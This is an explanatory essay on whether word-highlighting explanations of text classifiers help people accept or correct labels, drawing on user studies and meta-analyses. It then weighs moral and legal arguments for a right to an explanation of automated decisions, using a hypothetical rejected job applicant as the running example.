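A bank may highlight words in a text to help its clerks accept the classifier's label when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help in this way on hotel reviews, law-school questions, contracts and hate speech. Explanations often made people agree with the classifier more, which helps if it is more accurate than they are, but rarely made people better at noticing its mistakes.

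### What a fair test needs

Suppose the bank's classifier labels 900 of 1,000 messages correctly, and the bank tests two displays with its clerks. One shows the label and its probability, and the other adds highlights.

| Display | Clerk right when the classifier is right (900 messages) | Clerk right when the classifier is wrong (100 messages) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and probability | 855 | 50 | 905 |
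| Label, probability and highlights | 880 | 25 | 905 |

The clerks' total accuracy is the same with and without highlights, but with highlights they reject fewer right labels (20 instead of 45) and accept more wrong ones (75 instead of 50). Researchers call accepting a wrong label overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. A test that reports only total accuracy would not show this change, which could matter a great deal if most of the wrong labels are missed complaints.

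Both displays do slightly better than the classifier's 900. If the clerks would also have scored below 905 without the classifier, this is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. It is hard to achieve. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, r the share of its right labels that the clerk accepts, and w the share of its wrong labels that she corrects. Then

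joint accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

If the classifier's accuracy is a = 0.9, a clerk who rejects 5% of its correct labels has to correct 45% of its wrong ones to match that accuracy.

The result also depends on what the explanation is compared with. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the baseline should show people the label and the model's confidence. Most classifiers can supply a probability, and people can already take a low one as a sign that the label may be wrong. In all eight earlier studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues compared, people helped by a model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone.

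A study of whether explanations improve decisions needs a task that people might want help with. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) checked 53 datasets used to study explanations of language models. They asked whether anyone would act on the outputs, whether the inputs were realistic, and whether the task took people real effort or was one they did badly. Laptop reviews averaging 15 words failed the last test because readers can see at once whether they are favourable. Only 17 datasets passed all three tests, and only four of those also involved serious risks and had no quality problems.

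The model has to be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it needs no supervision, and whether a task has such a model can change quickly. On a set of contracts, the previous best model had an average F1 score of 59.6 out of 100 on the two main labels. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model that scored 84.1, which made it reasonable to pair people with a model on this task.

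Even separate counts can mislead, because a clerk who agrees with a wrong label may have made the same mistake independently. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe Schemmer and colleagues' remedy, in which people answer first without help and then again after seeing the model's label. Researchers can then count how often people correct a wrong first answer after seeing a right label, and how often they keep a right first answer after seeing a wrong label.

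### Deceptive hotel reviews

The most favourable accuracy results come from a task that people cannot do unaided. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones written by other crowd workers. A linear classifier labelled 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each version of the task had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews.

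| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and heat-map of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heat-map to the label made people's decisions more accurate by over ten percentage points. Adding a one-sentence statement of the classifier's accuracy instead helped slightly more, but in both cases people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every label. The baseline did not show the classifier's confidence, so the experiment cannot establish that the heat-map gave people anything a probability would not have.

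People with the heat-map followed the classifier's label 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time, which implies that they followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the labels at random would have been right 71.2% of the time. So nearly all of the benefit came from following the classifier more often, rather than from knowing when to follow it.

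Lai and Tan also tried a heat-map that shaded random words. People followed the label 73.4% of the time, less than with the real heat-map but significantly more than with no heat-map. Similarly, people followed the classifier more when told, falsely, that it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. This effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant 5 right answers out of 10.

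When people saw highlights but no label, their accuracy rose only slightly above chance. One participant noticed that "my" appeared often in a practice review that was fake, and looked for the same pattern in other reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that without the practice reviews, highlights alone might not have helped at all.

### Sentiment and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues designed a test in which participants would need to do more than follow the classifier. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks and chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people. In the first two tasks, participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and the model was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test, and the model was right 65% of the time. Participants learned the right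 answer after each item, and on the review tasks they could earn a bonus only by beating the model.

One group worked without the model. The others saw its label and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, one version of the explanation used LIME to highlight the words that supported the predicted label. Another also highlighted words for the opposite label in a second colour. An adaptive version highlighted words for both labels only when the model's confidence was below its median.

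On all three tasks, people who saw the model's label and confidence did better than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the model alone 84%, and people who saw its label and confidence 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people who also saw highlights for the predicted label were right 88% of the time.

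That average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people's accuracy on the model's errors was 5% higher when they saw highlights than when they saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could see those errors unaided, and suggest that noticing them taught people to rely on the model less.

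The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the model when its confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy. Doubting a label helps only if the person can then find the right answer. The confidence score was also a good warning by itself. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 with the lowest confidence contained seven of the model's eight errors.

For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out a convincing phrase for each side by hand, but these highlights helped participants no more than LIME's did. Participants still liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked highlights found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

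The law-school result needs a separate caution because the explanations had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for these questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, including arguments for wrong answers in the same tone as the rest. The experiment shows that a well-written argument can lead people to a wrong answer, which is also a risk when a language model writes reasons for its labels.

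### Estimating an explanation's value before a study

The two experiments may have had different results because the sentiment highlights contained little that readers did not already know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to check this before showing anyone an explanation.

An explanation provably cannot help a reader who already makes full use of the text and the label, because software computes the explanation from these and so cannot add information to them. It can help only people who fail to use everything in the text. How much it helps them depends on how much they miss and whether the explanation supplies it.

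To estimate this, researchers first collect decisions from people who have no explanation. They then calculate

possible gain = R(decision and explanation) − R(decision)

where R is the best average result that anyone could achieve from the information in brackets, knowing how often it goes with each true answer.

Suppose a clerk has sorted 100 messages as routine, but 20 are complaints, so she is right about 80. The word "nobody" is highlighted in 15 of the messages, and 12 of those are complaints. An ideal user who knew these numbers would reclassify all 15, gaining 12 right answers and losing 3, which would raise accuracy by nine percentage points to 89%. If only 6 of the 15 were complaints, the ideal user would keep all the clerk's decisions, and the highlights would add nothing to accuracy. They would still be informative, since complaints would be twice as common among the highlighted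 messages as among all 100, but they would not justify changing a decision.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the data from both experiments. For deceptive reviews, the heat-maps and similar reviews contained a fair amount of useful information that people's own decisions lacked. For sentiment, the explanations contained almost none, with one partial exception among the book reviews. Consistent with this, heat-maps raised accuracy on deceptive reviews by 10 points, while the effects on sentiment ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the failure of the sentiment explanations.

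They knew the results when they made this claim, so it still needs to be tested on a new study. The calculation also covers only what the explanation reveals directly. An explanation might also help by drawing a reader's attention to something in the text, and Guo and colleagues' method can only set an upper limit on that benefit. A low estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that an explanation is useful, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is useless.

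Their figures also weaken the favourable result for deceptive reviews. The random heat-map raised accuracy by 7 points and the real one by 10, with overlapping margins of error, so most of the improvement did not depend on which words were highlighted.

### Legal experts and contracts

Crowd workers judging hotel reviews have little at stake and no training. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues instead recruited people in legal jobs who had a background in law and administration. Participants read non-disclosure agreements and decided whether each statement agreed with the contract, contradicted it or concerned something it did not discuss. They had between 90 seconds and seven minutes per statement.

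The study compared five presentations and collected 1,108 annotations. In all five, participants could ask to see the model's label and confidence, but only after a delay meant to get them to start thinking for themselves. Four presentations added a fictional role as a legal assistant, a record of past errors and an "I don't know" option. Three of those also gave feedback after each decision. Participants saw the explanations after giving a first answer, which they could then change.

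| Presentation | F1 points below the model alone | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence on request | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| + role, record and "I don't know" | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| + feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| + feedback and highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| + feedback and influential training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

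In every presentation format, people helped by the model scored at least 9.5 F1 points lower than the model alone. They were right in at most about 28% of the cases where the model was wrong. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time.

The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of highlights and show the familiar pattern: with highlights, people gave more right answers when the model was right and fewer when it was wrong. But each presentation had only about 220 answers, and the model was wrong in roughly one case in nine, so the fall from 26.9% to 14.8% in those cases is a difference of about three answers. Highlights did not reliably reduce overreliance or underreliance, but the study is too small to show that they increased overreliance.

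Participants asked to see the label in only a little over half of the cases, and they often answered wrongly when the model was right, so overreliance was also not the main reason for the low scores. Apart from five people in a preliminary check, nobody did the task without the model, so it is unclear how much it helped.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think the difficulty is inherent in asking an expert to check a model's label. She has to study the contract long enough to form her own opinion before she can judge the label, and by then she has done most of the work. They doubt that showing her more information would solve this.

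### Referring only the doubtful cases

One suggestion is to let the model decide most cases and refer the rest to experts. The model mislabelled 237 of 2,091 test statements, or 11.3%. At the observed average of 212 seconds per statement, experts would need about 14 hours to review those 237, compared with 123 hours for all 2,091.

This projection assumes a system that refers all of the errors, and only the errors, to an expert. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried to build one by training or prompting other language models to recognise the first model's mistakes. The best of these models caught 30% of the mistakes. At that rate, about 71 of the 237 errors would reach an expert and 166 would be missed. Adding highlights to the input made the referral models slightly worse, although one might expect a useful explanation to reveal bad reasoning.

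The obvious alternative is to refer cases to people when the model has low confidence. That would have worked well for Bansal and colleagues' reviews, but on the contracts, the model's confidence did not correlate with its accuracy. Before sending its clerks only the doubtful messages, a bank should check on correctly labelled messages that the classifier gives lower probabilities to its wrong predictions than to its right ones.

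The referred cases may also be difficult for people. In a second study, 43 participants reviewed statements that the model had mislabelled, knowing that its label was probably wrong. Their F1 score was only 34.2. However, one of the researchers checked 29 of these cases and concluded that the dataset's answer was wrong in 11 of them. With those answers corrected, the participants' score on the 29 rose from 34.9 to 79.4. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore errors in the data, which exaggerated both the need for referral and the experts' weakness.

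The same participants said the highlighted words often helped them find the relevant clause, even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Highlights can therefore help a reader search a long document without showing whether the label is right.

### Faster moderators

Explanations might also save time without changing decisions. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this with 25 professional moderators from the social platform Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three formats:

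- the post alone, described as reported for possible harm
- the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke, which they call a generic explanation
- the post with its harmful phrases marked and labelled, which they call a structured explanation.

If a post calls immigrants parasites, a structured explanation marks "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. A generic explanation cites the rule against dehumanising speech but doesn't identify the words that broke it.

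Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations reduced this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while generic explanations had no measurable effect.

With structured explanations, nine of the moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. All three who became slower had started with this format. They may have needed time to adjust, because the posts were unlike those they usually reviewed. Calabrese and colleagues varied the order of the formats between moderators, so practice is unlikely to explain all of the average gain in speed.

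Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations, so the moderators did not get faster by simply accepting the explanations. They already knew the policy well and may have used the marked phrases only to find what they needed to judge.

However, the explanations were written by people for an existing dataset, not produced by a classifier. Calabrese and colleagues simulated a system's mistakes by including 10% harmless posts and attaching wrong explanations to another 10%. The best published model for producing such explanations had an F1 score of about 53 out of 100, far below the simulated quality. They used human explanations because a model that was wrong half the time would have made it impossible to measure the effect of correct explanations. The 7.4% is therefore what a much better model might achieve, and moderators complained even about the simulated errors.

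### Pooled results and the role of feedback

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation. People with a model's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, people alone or the model alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

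The relative ability of people and models mattered much more. When people were better than the model, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the model was better, the two together did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. A model was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, still below the model alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the model.

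A recent reanalysis suggests that most of these experiments gave participants little chance to benefit from explanations. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants cannot learn when a model's explanations accompany wrong labels. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (g = 0.30), although the margin of error includes zero.

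This comparison is between different studies, none of which assigned feedback at random. Experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as in how closely matched the people and the model were. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback to every group, and their participants outperformed the model, but those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the model's confidence. The legal experts also received feedback in three of the presentations and still did worse than the model alone. Berger and colleagues themselves call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

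Feedback is also scarce in practice. If a clerk accepts a wrong "routine" label, she may never learn that she missed a complaint. A bank could provide some feedback by mixing in messages whose correct labels it already knows.

Most of these experiments predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found similar overall results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

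That association is weak evidence that explanations now help people supervise a classifier. The analysis covers creative work as well as decisions, and excludes experiments with simple predictive models. An explanation from a generative system may also contain part of the answer, which helps people in a different way from highlighting words. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they treat the result as exploratory because explanations tended to occur together with other features of the experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

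### Where explanations helped

Explanations made people more accurate at spotting deceptive reviews, a task where they were barely better than chance and the classifier was far better. Almost anything that persuades people to agree with such a classifier will raise their accuracy, including random highlights. When judging sentiment, people were already about as accurate as the model, and agreeing with it more often introduced as many errors as it corrected. A bank should therefore measure its clerks' accuracy without the classifier before it interprets any improvement.

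The readers also differed in experience. The crowd workers were new to their tasks, while the moderators had applied hate-speech rules for a living and needed no help to decide, though explanations made them faster. The legal experts had similar advantages, but a contract takes minutes to read, and they still had to understand a clause after locating it.

The moderators' results also suggest that an explanation's form matters. Naming the rule had no effect, but marking the offending words and saying how each related to the rule saved time. A moderator can quickly check such a claim against the post, whereas a heat-map contains no such claim to check. Fok and Weld propose that explanations aid decisions only if they let people verify the answer. Guo and colleagues reject this as a general rule, since an explanation could also help by warning that the model is unreliable. In these text experiments,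 however, explanations seldom warned people effectively.

### Debugging as a separate use

A developer looking for faults in a classifier uses highlights to choose which words to test by rerunning it, and does not have to accept or reject a label. If a highlight misleads her, she wastes a test but does not make a wrong decision about a customer. A good highlight may lead to a correction that affects thousands of messages. Explanations may therefore be useful for debugging even where they failed in the experiments on assisted decisions.

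The planted-shortcut experiments showed that some methods rank the word responsible at the top, but they did not test whether a person would then recognise it as a fault. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing this with a simulated audit. They trained two small language models on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. A judge had to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, given a comment and the most important internal features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model.

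The three most important features together contained nearly all the information needed for the best possible decision, but the judge, a language model (Qwen3-14B) standing in for a human auditor, made little use of it. Seeing one or two features did not improve its accuracy, seeing three raised it by 2 percentage points, and seeing five raised it by 4. The size of the effect in people is therefore unknown, but the judge's limited use of the information suggests that auditors may need training in how to read such explanations.

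Explanations can also mislead developers. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when considering them for use. If all the highlighted words look sensible, a developer has no suspicious word to test, but that isn't evidence that the classifier is ready for use.

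## The moral case for a right to an explanation

Suppose a company advertises for a warehouse shift supervisor and receives 2,000 applications. A text classifier labels each one "interview" or "reject", and nobody reads the 1,900 that it rejects. One of those letters contains these sentences:

> I have run a night shift of twelve people for two years. Before that I spent three years at home caring for my father. My forklift licence is due for renewal in May.

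The classifier gave the letter a probability of 0.81 for "reject". Removing the sentence about the applicant's father would lower the probability to 0.35, and she would get an interview. A renewed licence would lower it only to 0.80.

In experiments on assisted decisions, explanations rarely made people's decisions more accurate, so these results give a company little reason to tell an applicant why it turned her down. But most defenders of a right to an explanation argue that the company would owe her its reasons even if giving them didn't improve its decisions.

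### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) starts from a general account of rights. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose a burden small enough that nobody could reasonably reject the right.

The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the law. She sees the same problem in Washington, D.C., which used a model's scores to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers could find no one to explain the scores.

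This interest matters most when people cannot avoid an institution, because it can coerce them or because it distributes something they can hardly do without. The applicant can ignore one warehouse, but she probably needs a job.

Vredenburgh also argues that people need an explanation and not just evidence. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same score and no lawyer in the family would not have complained, because they could not have known that anything was wrong.

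An accurate list of highlighted words would put the applicant in much the same position as Behm. She would see "three years at home caring" in bold and know what had counted against her, but not why the company thinks a career break matters in a supervisor. She might well guess that there is no good reason, but if the list had highlighted "twelve" instead, she would have nothing to argue with.

Vredenburgh therefore asks instead for the rule behind the decision and the main reasons for having it, so that people can object to it, and for an account of what people generally have to do to get the outcome they want. Highlights could show the applicant that deleting the sentence about her father would get her an interview, though it wouldn't make her a better supervisor. Vredenburgh wants explanations that encourage people to acquire what the job requires. But an applicant who needs work has good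 reason to want to know about that sentence too, and only an explanation of her own case is sure to include it.

Knowing a system's general rule can be enough to correct an individual mistake. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and could receive a false demand for repayment. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their demands without knowing anything more about their own cases.

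The company has no such formula to publish, because its classifier learned from old applications. The company may not even know that career breaks count against people. Vredenburgh suggests imitating an opaque model with simpler rules, and accepts that these may be only approximately true. But the rules can disagree with the classifier on individual texts, so an applicant could receive a rule that had nothing to do with her rejection.

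Vredenburgh is cautious about hiring. She would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules when a decision seriously harms them or withholds something they are entitled to. She treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender must explain every refusal. She treats a single job as a benefit with lower stakes, so an employer may have to justify its procedure only once there is evidence of unfairness. She also says that personal explanations matter less when banks use different credit-scoring models. By the same reasoning, they matter more if every warehouse in the region has bought the same classifier, because all of them would then reject the applicant for the sentence about her father.

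### Reasons as a form of respect

If the applicant has already found a better job, she no longer needs to contest the rejection or improve her next letter, so the argument from self-advocacy gives the company little reason to answer her. A different argument still applies, which is that giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can understand and judge them.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, make this argument about government agencies. They consider giving people adequate reasons a significant part of respecting their agency, and worry that inscrutable algorithms will gradually shrink the part of public life that anyone can explain. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman (2026) quotes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, hold the related view that a fair procedure lets defendants present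 their side even when this is not necessary to reach the right result.

A private employer may not have the same duty as the state, which has power over people whether or not they apply for anything. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) base the right on trust, which suits business better. They argue that informed consent already includes a right to an explanation afterwards. This fits the applicant, who agreed to let the company process her letter but could not have foreseen how a classifier would label it.

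The applicant can ask the company to justify her rejection, because the company chose the classifier and acts on its labels. This answers the objection that a classifier only computes a probability, so it has no reasons to give and it makes no sense to ask it for any. Highlighted words show what influenced the calculation, but a reason has to be something the company is prepared to defend. A manager who had to write "we rejected you because you cared for your father" would probably reconsider the decision before signing the letter.

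### Accountability to the public

Other people besides the applicant have an interest in how the company selects its staff. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, are concerned with whether anyone can judge if the basis of such decisions is defensible. They sympathise with the demand for explanations because, as they wrote in a draft of the article, "what is unexplainable is usually unaccountable". But they think the demand combines two separate problems. A model may be inscrutable, meaning nobody can fully grasp how it works, or its rules may be non-intuitive, meaning people can see what the rules are but not why they should hold.

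Highlights help a little with the first problem but not with the second. Readers think the rejection unfair if "caring" is in bold and reasonable if "licence" is, but they are going by intuition in both cases. Selbst and Barocas find this unsatisfying because much of the value of machine learning lies in finding statistical relationships that defy intuition. The word "twelve", for example, might predict something relevant about supervisors.

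They recommend explaining how people developed the model as well as the model itself. The company might have to disclose that it trained the classifier on ten years of its own recruiters' decisions, and that nobody checked whether people with career breaks did the job worse. The applicant would learn more from this about whether her rejection was justified than she could from any highlighting.

However, a union, a journalist or a regulator could use the same information, and the company would only have to publish it once. Some unfairness also can't be seen in a single case. Vredenburgh mentions an American rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it is below about 80% of the most successful group's rate. If the classifier passed 6% of men and 4% of women, the ratio would be 67%, but no woman could discover this from her own letter. Accountability is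 therefore a clearer reason for a duty to publish than for a right that each applicant holds.

### A false but convincing list

Now suppose the company does send highlights, and they mark "licence" and "renewal". The applicant finds this plausible. She pays to renew the licence early, applies for the next vacancy with a letter that is otherwise the same, and gets another rejection.

The applicant is worse off than if the company had sent nothing. Vredenburgh notes that false explanations lead people to change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals, and can stop them from holding decision-makers to account. The applicant has lost money and is no longer suspicious. If the company had stayed silent, she might have wondered about the sentence on her father and complained.

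Whether the company wronged her as well as harming her depends partly on what it knew. If it knew that its highlighting method often picks the wrong words, it deceived her. If it trusted the method without testing it, it was careless, because it could have changed the licence sentence, run the classifier again and found that the label stayed the same. That carelessness is hard to excuse, because some well-known methods are unreliable.

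A false list could also benefit the applicant, since the renewed licence might get her a job at another warehouse. She would then have no complaint about the consequences, but the company would still have given her a false account of its reasons when she had asked for the truth. According to the argument from respect, that is wrong whatever its effects.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explanations of opaque models "fool's gold". They prefer models that people can interpret directly, where these are appropriate, and would openly accept any loss of accuracy. Such models would protect the applicant from a false list, but if one subtracted points for "caring", the people who use it would still have to defend that.

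### The decision or the mechanism

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the demand that AI be explicable. He thinks some actions call for an explanation because they can harm someone, whoever or whatever performs them, so the requirement should apply to those actions rather than to AI in general. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be absurd to conclude that children must be explicable in general.

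Robbins accepts that people should get reasons for serious decisions. He thinks such decisions call for considerations that someone can check, which he treats as a separate matter from whether the outcome is right. A person can choose the best move in chess for a bad reason, such as that it makes the board look balanced. Similarly, the classifier might have been correct to reject the applicant because she really is a poor supervisor, but her father's illness, which it relied on, would still be a bad reason to reject her.

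Robbins argues, more radically, that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. To use an explanation, a recruiter must know which considerations are acceptable. But if she knows that, she could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. He concludes that opaque models should not be used for decisions that require an explanation.

This argument is less convincing for text. A recruiter may know that experience of running a shift is an acceptable reason for a decision and a career break is not, but she cannot list every way 2,000 people will describe their experience. One writes "ran a night shift" and another "looked after goods-in when the boss was away". She can recognise a bad reason even if she cannot write a program that covers all the good ones. Machine learning could help find the relevant passages, even if the company should decide in advance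 what to look for.

Buijsman takes a position between the two. He agrees that the final decision is what people must be able to explain, and thinks opaque AI can support that decision as long as people do more than check its output. Having a recruiter approve the classifier's labels would not be enough. Buijsman reports an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with AI help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task, and a recruiter who hardly reads the letter has no reasons of her own to give the applicant.

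### Whether there is a general right

Buijsman discusses several critics who think that only reliable outcomes matter. Among them, London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and Krishnan argues that auditors can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without any explanation of the model. On this view, the company should make its classifier accurate and fair, and the applicant has no further claim.

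Buijsman replies on the critics' own terms, arguing that decisions improve over time if people can challenge them. Someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning has to know what the reasoning was. Information about the system's purpose, data and error rates lets people object to the system as a whole, but it does not help someone whose letter an otherwise acceptable system has misjudged. He concedes that if an opaque system still led to better results, the argument from outcomes would favour using it.

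Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider several versions, including a right to reasons for a particular bureaucratic decision and a right to an account of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. All three objections could apply to the applicant's case. An audit could find discrimination without her help. The company may be unable to find out why its classifier rejected her. And she might gain more from having a person reread her letter than from learning why the software marked it down.

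Many applicants would accept the last suggestion, but a second reader would correct only her case. If nobody asks why the classifier rejected her, it will go on rejecting people who have cared for their parents. An audit might miss this too, unless someone thought to compare applicants with and without career breaks.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. However, nobody knows how rare they are among job applications, and they would be hard to count while employers don't disclose their reasons. Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of policy. This objection has less force against Vredenburgh, who applies her argument to opaque bureaucracies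 as well. On her account, a tired recruiter who rejects 1,900 letters without explanation is no better than a classifier that does the same.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, make the narrower criticism that an explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is true and the person can check it independently. They argue that insisting on such explanations makes decisions worse when the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way. For example, a recruiter choosing a supervisor may not know what she values in a candidate until she finds it. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, though legality, fairness and trust can each require a full explanation in some cases.

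Their two conditions are a useful test of what the company sends. The applicant cannot check a list of highlights, but she could check the statement that her letter would have passed without the sentence about her father, provided the company let her submit the shortened letter and see the new label. This explanation is much more limited than the one Cordasco and Véliz have in mind, and providing it would not change how the company makes its decisions.

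### The burden of asking

Edwards and Veale (2017) object on more practical grounds. The subtitle of their article *Slave to the Algorithm* calls a right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for", and they warn that the right may burden the individuals it is meant to help. Vredenburgh takes this seriously. She thinks it neither realistic nor desirable to expect people to work through explanations from every institution that affects them, because people have other things to do with their lives.

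The burden on the company is much smaller if it explains its decisions only on request. If 5% of the 1,900 rejected applicants ask, and a recruiter spends ten minutes checking each explanation, the checks would take about 16 hours. Explaining every rejection would take about 317 hours. The applicant doesn't have to ask, so the burden of reading explanations is no argument against giving her one when she does. The evidence that highlights fail to help clerks is no argument against it either, because she isn't trying to decide whether to accept a label.

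But if people have to ask for an explanation, the right favours those who know when to ask. The applicant may not know that software rejected her, and without some training she may not see what is wrong with the explanation she receives. If she sent letters to 60 companies, she would have to make 60 requests and compare the replies to find out that her career break was the common factor. The people with the least time and confidence would use the right least, although they may need it most.

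Vredenburgh answers that people should have access to free experts and advocates, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. Such an expert could explain a reply, help with a complaint and notice when many people report the same kind of rejection. Robbins describes Edwards and Veale's distinction between model-centric explanations, which cover training data, performance and tests for bias, and subject-centric explanations, which concern one person's case. This distinction suggests how to divide the work. Experts could study the model-centric explanations on behalf of all the applicants, and the company would have to produce subject-centric explanations only for those who ask.

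## What the law requires

European and American law already requires some organisations to explain decisions that a text classifier may have helped to make. These duties have different moral grounds, and none was designed for explanations that highlight words in a text.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that controls the use of the personal data | The person the data describe | On request, normally within a month |
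| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | The person its decision affects | On request, with no stated deadline |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The hosting service, such as a social platform | The user whose content or account it restricts | Unasked, by the time the restriction starts |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The applicant it turns down | Normally within 30 days of a complete application |

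If the warehouse company is in the European Union, the applicant whose letter its classifier rejected could try to bring a claim under the first two. The bank customer whose complaint went to the general queue probably has no claim under any of the four. The bank did not refuse her credit or take down anything she had posted, and sorting complaints is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the GDPR, she would have to show that the delay affected her about as seriously as a legal decision would.

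### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

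Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An organisation has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex.

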